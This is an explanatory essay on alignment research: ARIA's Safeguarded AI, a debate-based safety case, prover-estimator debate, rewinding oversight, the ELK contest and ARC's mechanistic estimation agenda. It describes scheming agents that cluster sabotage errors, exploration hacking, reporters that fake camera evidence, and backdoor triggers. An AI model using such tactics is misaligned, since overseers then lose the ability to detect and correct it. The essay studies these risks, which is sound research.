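Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate enough models must be possible too. But people may not be able to check a model that an AI can use, as in the SmartVault. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly, and suggest proving safety for a range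 of possible human behaviour instead.

The specification "never give harmful advice" is similarly hard to define formally. "Never give advice that you believe is harmful" may be easier to define, but checking that an AI follows it requires a reliable way to find out what the AI believes, which is the problem ARC was trying to solve.

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice as the first director of *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

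In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents write formally verified software. It is due to end in late 2027.

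Verified software is a more modest goal, but people have already achieved it on a small scale. Ammann cites seL4, an operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A proof checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof, so people can use code from an AI they don't trust if its proof is valid and they have specified the right properties. Ammann therefore expects people to spend their effort on checking specifications and assumptions. However, this makes only the AI's verified products safe and doesn't limit what the AI does elsewhere.

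### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one at the UK AI Security Institute for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. Training consists of debates, with rewards that depend on human judgement. The developers have to defend four claims:

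1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could do much better with another strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with that error rate can't do unacceptable damage.

A theorem is meant to support much of the second claim, while the others depend mostly on measurements and on how the developers set up the datacentre. The fourth restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where no small group of decisions can do much harm. Let $r$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the delay before retraining, and $T$ the number of time steps. The total loss compared with an aligned agent is then of order

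$$r k \sqrt{T} + r\,\varepsilon' T$$

Averaged over the steps, the first term shrinks over time, but the second stays at $r\varepsilon'$. Developers can accept this constant average if $r$ is small, but not if a single decision could be catastrophic.

Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every error is as harmful as it can be, and ask how many errors sabotage would take. Suppose sabotage requires 50 bad actions in one run, and the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. An average run then contains 10 bad actions. If errors were independent, 50 in one run would be practically impossible. But an agent could have the same average by taking 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others. A scheming agent might well behave like this, so developers also have to limit how errors cluster.

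The largest gap is in the first claim. A model might deliberately avoid trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out, but they suggest several ideas, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed, to see whether the first finds winning moves it had been avoiding. The argument also depends on human judges having no serious systematic biases. They conclude that it "is not strong with current techniques".

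*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a system they have already built.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The theorem behind the second claim has to account for obfuscated arguments. Suppose $x$ is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the numbers below $x$ into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. A quick test shows both debaters that $x$ isn't prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false. But neither can find out which without factoring $x$, so the honest debater can't point to the mistake.

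*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims and Bob only has to say how probable each one is. Alice wins points by showing that a particular probability is too high or too low. If she can't locate the flaw in her own argument either, she can't reliably show that Bob's doubts are misplaced, so obfuscation no longer helps her win.

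An honest Alice needs a stable argument. If the argument has stability parameter $\rho$ and each smaller claim has at most a probability $e$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho e$. For example, $\rho$ is 4 when two thirds of studies find that a drug works and the question is what the majority found. Instability makes the method less useful but not less safe, because Alice loses on average when she relies on an unstable argument.

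Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at an approximate equilibrium Alice answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\varepsilon$ on questions drawn from the training distribution. This is a high-probability guarantee like those in learning theory, and its conditions are demanding. In a debate of depth $d$, two conditions must each hold with probability $1 - \varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$: the argument is stable, and Alice can answer every sub-question. With $\rho = 4$, $d = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each condition can fail on only about one question in 410,000 for the theorem to guarantee 95% accuracy.

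The July 2026 version also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Three of the researchers found the error. A safety case that relied on the earlier theorem would have needed repair even if all its measurements were correct.

### Checking a model that can't remember

Debate also assumes that one of two equally capable AIs argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses only one AI, an untrusted prover that has to convince a much weaker verifier that it has carried out a long computation correctly. Some steps of the computation consist of asking a person or looking something up. This can't work for every computation, because one wrong answer among millions might change the result. The method therefore requires either the computation to be robust, meaning that changing a small share of the answers doesn't affect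 the result, or the answers to have a special algebraic structure.

If a computation stays correct even when up to 5% of the answers are wrong, a prover has to falsify more than 5% of them to justify a false result. A verifier who checks 60 answers at random then has over a 95% chance of finding a false one.

The prover could still adapt its later answers to the verifier's earlier questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, so that it can't remember the others. A cheating prover succeeds at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power, and repeated checks reduce that further. In a small experiment with a handwritten-digit classifier, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, while the largest computation had size $2^{26}$, or about 67 million.

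This guarantee holds for any model that training could produce, provided the model can't store information where rewinding doesn't erase it. But it covers only questions that developers can turn into a robust computation, with mostly reliable answers at each step. Nobody knows how to do this for the SmartVault when the AI uses a trick that no person would recognise.

Such oversight protocols are not yet standard practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

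### What developers must know about training

| Standard | What developers must know about training | What else they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of failures | Only how the model did on random cases | That later cases come from the same source, and that a few failures are tolerable |
| Worst case over probable worlds | Roughly how probable each way of generalising is | That the true one is on the list |
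| Proof relative to a world model | Nothing | That the model and the specification are good enough |
| Safety case based on debate | That it reached an approximate equilibrium without exploration hacking | That judges are reliable and the stakes are low |
| Checks with rewinding | Nothing | That the question reduces to a robust computation, and that the model has no outside memory |

Suppose the owner of the diamond doesn't know whether training has produced the direct translator or the human simulator. Tests on random cases can't distinguish the two. Under the rule about probable worlds, the human simulator counts only if somebody has given it a high enough prior probability. In debate, an opponent could expose the tampering, but only if training has taught it to and a person can follow the argument.

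A proof could avoid the question by checking the vault's plan directly, without a reporter, but this would require a model of the vault detailed enough to include the attack, which the owner doesn't have. But for a firewall, people can write the specification and a computer can check the proof, so developers can get a useful guarantee without knowing how the AI that wrote the code generalises.

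## What research held to the standard has produced

No known method of training the reporter in the diamond example meets the worst-case standard, but nobody has shown that it's impossible. Five years of work have produced many failure stories, a change of approach at ARC, and some methods for predicting what a neural network will do on average without running it.

### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano's 2021 forecasts allow a rough check on progress. He gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story, a 50% chance of a worst-case solution to the diamond problem, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the researchers' whole picture of the problem. He and his colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

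According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the hard part at first seemed to be finding any loss function that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. Several of the report's techniques seemed to do this in the simplest version of the problem, so it was no longer clear that any fundamental obstacle existed.

The first two forecasts had no deadline, so neither has failed yet. The third, a hope for 2022, is harder to judge but seems not to have been met. ARC adopted a new approach late that year that changed its picture of the problem, but the approach was neither a solution nor an explanation of why there isn't one.

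### 197 proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it handled every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it. An entry with a promising or surprising enough idea could win $50,000.

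Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded a total of $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but nobody won the top prize.

ARC then published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. Most entries explored ideas ARC's researchers had already considered, though several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them.

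One family of proposals relied on continuity, penalising reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. If this takes a second, people watching will notice. If the robber keeps getting faster, the screen eventually goes up between two frames and nobody can tell. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, while the human simulator suddenly switches to "the diamond is safe". The breaker replies that the predictor might store its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then change its state only slightly but change what it believes a lot, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

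Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI, for example to work out the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, but a reporter could also pass on information through its choice of words, or through made-up answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

A third idea was to train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors. Honesty may be the easiest policy for the first reporter, and each later one would need only a small update. However, a predictor might start modelling the world in a second way, as someone who had tracked every cell in the Game of Life might start to think in terms of moving objects. An honest reporter would then need a new translation, and simulating a person might be easier to learn.

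Some of these replies required the breaker to be more pessimistic than before. One proposal compressed the predictor's state before the reporter saw it, and ARC admitted that it wasn't clear whether the bad strategy it described in reply was computationally feasible. The contest therefore shows that people who accept the breaker's assumptions can keep finding failures, but it is weaker evidence that the proposals would fail in practice.

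Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, said after the contest that a complete worst-case solution was still plausible, with perhaps a one in three chance. He didn't expect ARC to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason no solution could exist. A commenter thought this was a mistake, arguing that many models fit the training data, so a solution has to exploit some structure in the model, which it can't do if it must work for every model.

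### From answers to reasons

Before the contest, ARC suspected that better training data would not be enough, and that the loss would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. The counterexamples show why, because if training rewards a pattern in the reporter's answers, the breaker can usually describe a reporter that produces the pattern without being honest.

The 2021 report also mentioned in passing that the direct translator and the human simulator may both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The translator's answers are consistent because they all describe one world, and the simulator's because they all come from one model of a person. A method that could identify these reasons could distinguish the two reporters even when their answers matched.

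In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano applied this idea to the predictor itself. He wanted to tell whether the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will be there or because someone will tamper with the camera. Developers would first find an explanation of why the camera normally shows a diamond, then treat an input as suspicious if the model's prediction on it did not fit that explanation. On Filan's AI safety research podcast (2023), Xu discussed the plan as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing in advance what it would look like.

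This requires a precise account of what an explanation is. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but nobody expects to prove much about a large network, so ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which mathematicians use to predict facts they can't prove. Many of these arguments presume that two things are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't.

A standard example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near $n$ is prime with a frequency of about $1/\ln n$, which is roughly one in 14 near a million. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime with frequency

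$$\frac{1}{(\ln n)^2}$$

or about one in 191. Adding this up over all $n$ gives infinity, so there should be infinitely many twin primes. The argument can be wrong in detail, but it can also be improved. If $n$ is odd then so is $n+2$, for example, which makes it likelier that both are prime. Taking account of all such facts about division by small primes multiplies the estimate by about 1.32, to one in 145.

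ARC hopes that surprising behaviour in a neural network can be explained in the same way, by starting with a crude estimate and then pointing out the structure that makes it wrong. This hope rests on the belief, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, that there is some structural reason whenever a simple heuristic estimate is far off. The explanations would be mathematical objects that a computer finds during training, and people wouldn't have to understand them.

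### Never assume that the unseen resembles the seen

By 2026 the agenda had become more concrete. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's own view of the Alignment Research Center's work, describes a plan in which developers monitor training to detect structure as it enters the model and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. The estimator uses the advice to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and the developers then train the model to reduce that estimate. The plan doesn't require the model to ever misbehave in a test.

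ARC calls such an estimator mechanistic. ARC has no exact definition of the word, but it usually gives the rule that you can't assume behaviour you haven't seen is like behaviour you have seen. If the loss is low on 100 random inputs, for instance, you can't assume that the average loss is low. The rule also applies to parts of the model, so you can't assume that two neurons are correlated in general just because they are correlated on 100 samples.

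The post illustrates the rule with a problem about whole numbers. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over all numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers at random and the values add up to 60. Assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, the sampling estimate is $60/1000$, or 0.06.

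The mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common and that the value for one number says nothing about the others. The unchecked numbers then contribute zero, and the estimate is

$$\frac{60}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000006$$

If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about $1/\sqrt{2^{30}}$, or 0.00003, away from zero. The typical error from sampling 1,000 numbers is about 0.03, a thousand times as large. If the presumptions were badly wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC is betting that in such cases there would be an argument showing why, which someone could give the estimator as advice.

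ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, generalises from this. The conjecture is that for every network design and level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design.

### Networks with random weights

The best evidence for the conjecture so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. ARC has an algorithm that takes the weights $\theta$ of such a network and estimates

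$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[f_\theta(x)\big]$$

which is its average output on random inputs drawn from a bell curve. For a given error, averaged over random choices of $\theta$, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling.

The method, cumulant propagation, is named after cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the higher ones describe departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and uses them to calculate those of the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output.

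A single neuron shows how this can beat sampling. Suppose it has two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiplies them by 3 and 4. The sum $z$ has variance $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. If the neuron passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, its average output is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, z)] = \frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.995$$

Getting a typical error of 0.01 by sampling would take about 85,000 runs. The algorithm has to approximate for later layers, because their inputs are no longer independent or exactly bell-shaped. Including more cumulants generally makes the estimate more accurate.

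According to AIcrowd, which runs machine learning competitions, ARC's methods beat sampling when the layers are wide but break down as the number of layers grows. Width probably helps because a sum of many nearly independent terms roughly follows a bell curve, while each extra layer adds to the errors from earlier layers.

The two organisations opened a contest in 2026 to find better methods. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by a contestant using the name skibidi toilet (2026), gives the terms of the first phase. The networks have 32 layers of 256 neurons, and an entry may use $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ arithmetic operations, enough to run a network roughly 65,000 times. The score, which should be as low as possible, is the mean squared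 error multiplied by the share of the budget used. Halving the number of runs in plain sampling doubles the squared error and leaves the score unchanged, so a better score requires a more efficient method.

That doesn't have to be an explanation, though. The same contestant used the fact that, in these networks, doubling the input doubles the output. The entry can therefore average over the length of the input exactly, leaving only an average over directions, which it estimates by evaluating a function at carefully chosen points. This still infers the network's behaviour in some directions from its behaviour in others, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) forbids in its rule. A good score is therefore only indirect evidence of progress towards mechanistic estimation. ARC lists the contest's launch among its recent posts, but no results.

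The larger gap is between random networks and trained ones. A network with random weights has no goals and can't deceive anyone. Training adds the structure that matters for safety. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it as advice. He says good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

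### What remains of the worst case

ARC's aims still resemble the worst-case standard. David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025, describes his former colleagues as committed to solving alignment in the worst case. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary, lists "Worst Case" as the agenda's target. The rule about unseen behaviour comes from the same concern as the human simulator.

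ARC's daily work has shifted toward the average case. The matching sampling principle is about the average over random networks, so a single network on which the estimator fails badly doesn't refute it. ARC hopes to return to the worst case by finding enough structure in a trained network to treat it as a typical member of some narrower family. It also wants to watch the training process, because the theorems on backdoors suggest that inspecting only the finished network could be hopeless.

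The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also treats the model differently from its surroundings. A mechanistic estimator can't derive how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so it has to estimate this from samples. The ARC researcher accepts this because gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature that way. This is close to Shlegeris's distinction between an opponent and an unlucky draw, except that Shlegeris doesn't regard gradient descent as an opponent.

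ARC's research also follows the standard less closely because ARC assumes that explaining a network isn't much harder than training it. If the assumption is false, ARC's method would take too much computation to be competitive. The standard allows stated assumptions, but Christiano gives this one less than even odds, so by his estimate ARC has set aside the more likely case.

### The objections of a former colleague

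Matolcsi joined ARC as a theoretical researcher in October 2023 and left because he had come to doubt its plans. In 2025, with ARC's support, he wrote a series of posts explaining his doubts. He gives the full agenda roughly a 0% chance of working, whereas his colleagues, as he understood it, usually gave it 10–20%. He thinks the work might still produce some useful technique.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what its training data contain, and nothing in the network explains why. An explanation of the model has to assume such facts. But if it could also assume that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, it would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi didn't see how to separate the facts an explanation may assume from those it must explain.

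He also thought the search for explanations could waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive.

One commenter replied that ordinary training already determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from a general rule, so a well-designed loss for explanations could do the same. Matolcsi disagreed, saying that training can do this because it favours simple models that predict well. Favouring simplicity doesn't rule out scheming, he said, and the search for explanations would have to be certain to find any scheming.

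Someone from ARC answered in 2025 that the best case for the agenda was a more modest goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. After further thought, the same person agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of unexplained facts.

In 2026 ARC set a more ambitious goal of explaining everything in a purely computational system, taking only facts about the outside data as given. In 2025 its researchers had thought they might have to accept the value of a queen in chess without explanation. They now think they should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and that this would be more accurate than playing out games.

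They also changed their view of what an explanation is for. An estimator $G_m(X \mid \pi)$ estimates a quantity $X$, given an explanation $\pi$ and an amount of computation $m$. For a network with a trillion parameters, they hope to learn a single $\pi$ of about the same size during training that would help answer typical questions about the network. They no longer have to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation, because the estimator can work out unimportant details with more computation.

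ARC would prefer simple facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that favours simple facts should avoid it and look for the mechanism that produces the behaviour. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about where to draw the line, and it makes the agenda easier to refute, since ARC can't excuse a failure on a purely computational task by calling the behaviour a brute fact. It also makes the first step far more ambitious, as ARC concedes, and nobody has yet tested the part about real data.

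### False alarms and rare disasters

Matolcsi objected separately to ARC's two intended uses for explanations, one of which was detecting anomalies. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI saves the diamond with a swarm of its own. Nothing like this happened in training, so the camera shows the diamond for an unusual reason, and an anomaly detector might raise the alarm just as it would for tampering. The detector might also miss a real seizure of power, because an AI that behaved well in training only to gain power later would be acting from the same motive as before.

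ARC's idea for recognising tampering was to cancel half of an AI's actions and check whether the cameras still agree with each other. If the AI is honestly guarding a diamond, a robber may then get it, but the cameras will still agree. If the AI is faking the pictures, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. The test fails when the robber is trying to fake the pictures and an honest AI is defending the cameras. Cancelling half of the AI's actions leaves half the cameras undefended, so they disagree and the AI appears to be tampering. Matolcsi says that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

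The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has largely come to agree with his assessment on this point. The ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic about it, but the plan now lists it as optional.

The other use was to estimate the probability of rare disasters, which is still central. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when a prompt has three particular properties, and each occurs in 2 out of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability

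$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}$$

But if they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high. Whether they do depends on what people type, and the model's weights may contain no information about that. ARC told Matolcsi that its estimates only had to be as good as the model's own knowledge, since a scheming model can't plan around a correlation it doesn't know about. He found this reasonable for scheming but not for accidents. He also never understood what "knowledge" meant here, and he suspected that extracting a schemer's own estimate was the same problem as the original one about the diamond.

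A deliberate trigger can be harder still. Christiano's example is an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a certain 617-digit number, which nobody can yet compute. Any test distribution that people could write down would give those factors at most an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be almost zero. Training the model to lower that estimate would hardly affect its plan to misbehave. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method. Monitoring training might help, because the plan has to enter the weights at some point, but nobody has shown how to recognise it when it does.

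Experimental evidence on rare events was also thin when Matolcsi wrote. ARC's first methods did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that samples more often from inputs where the rare event is more likely, then corrects for the oversampling. The later results on random networks are better, but they concern average outputs, and an estimator can get an average nearly right while missing an event that happens once in a billion runs.

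### Christiano's odds in 2026

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. He gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before such AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about the models' behaviour that can't be answered by sampling.

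The 10% estimate is at the bottom of the range Matolcsi attributed to his colleagues. It isn't directly comparable with the 25–50% estimate from 2021, which had no deadline and was for a method that looked sound on paper.

Christiano thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He estimates that ARC's next few years of work might lower that risk from 20% to 19.6%, after accounting for the chance of failure and for smaller benefits along the way. If the whole reduction came from the 10% of cases in which ARC succeeds, the risk would fall by an average of 4 percentage points in those cases. He considers this an exceptional return for a project of ARC's size.

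If he is wrong, he also expects to find out sooner than he would have in 2021. He says the new bet is specific enough that, if it fails, ARC has a significant chance of realising this within 6 to 12 months, or by August 2027.
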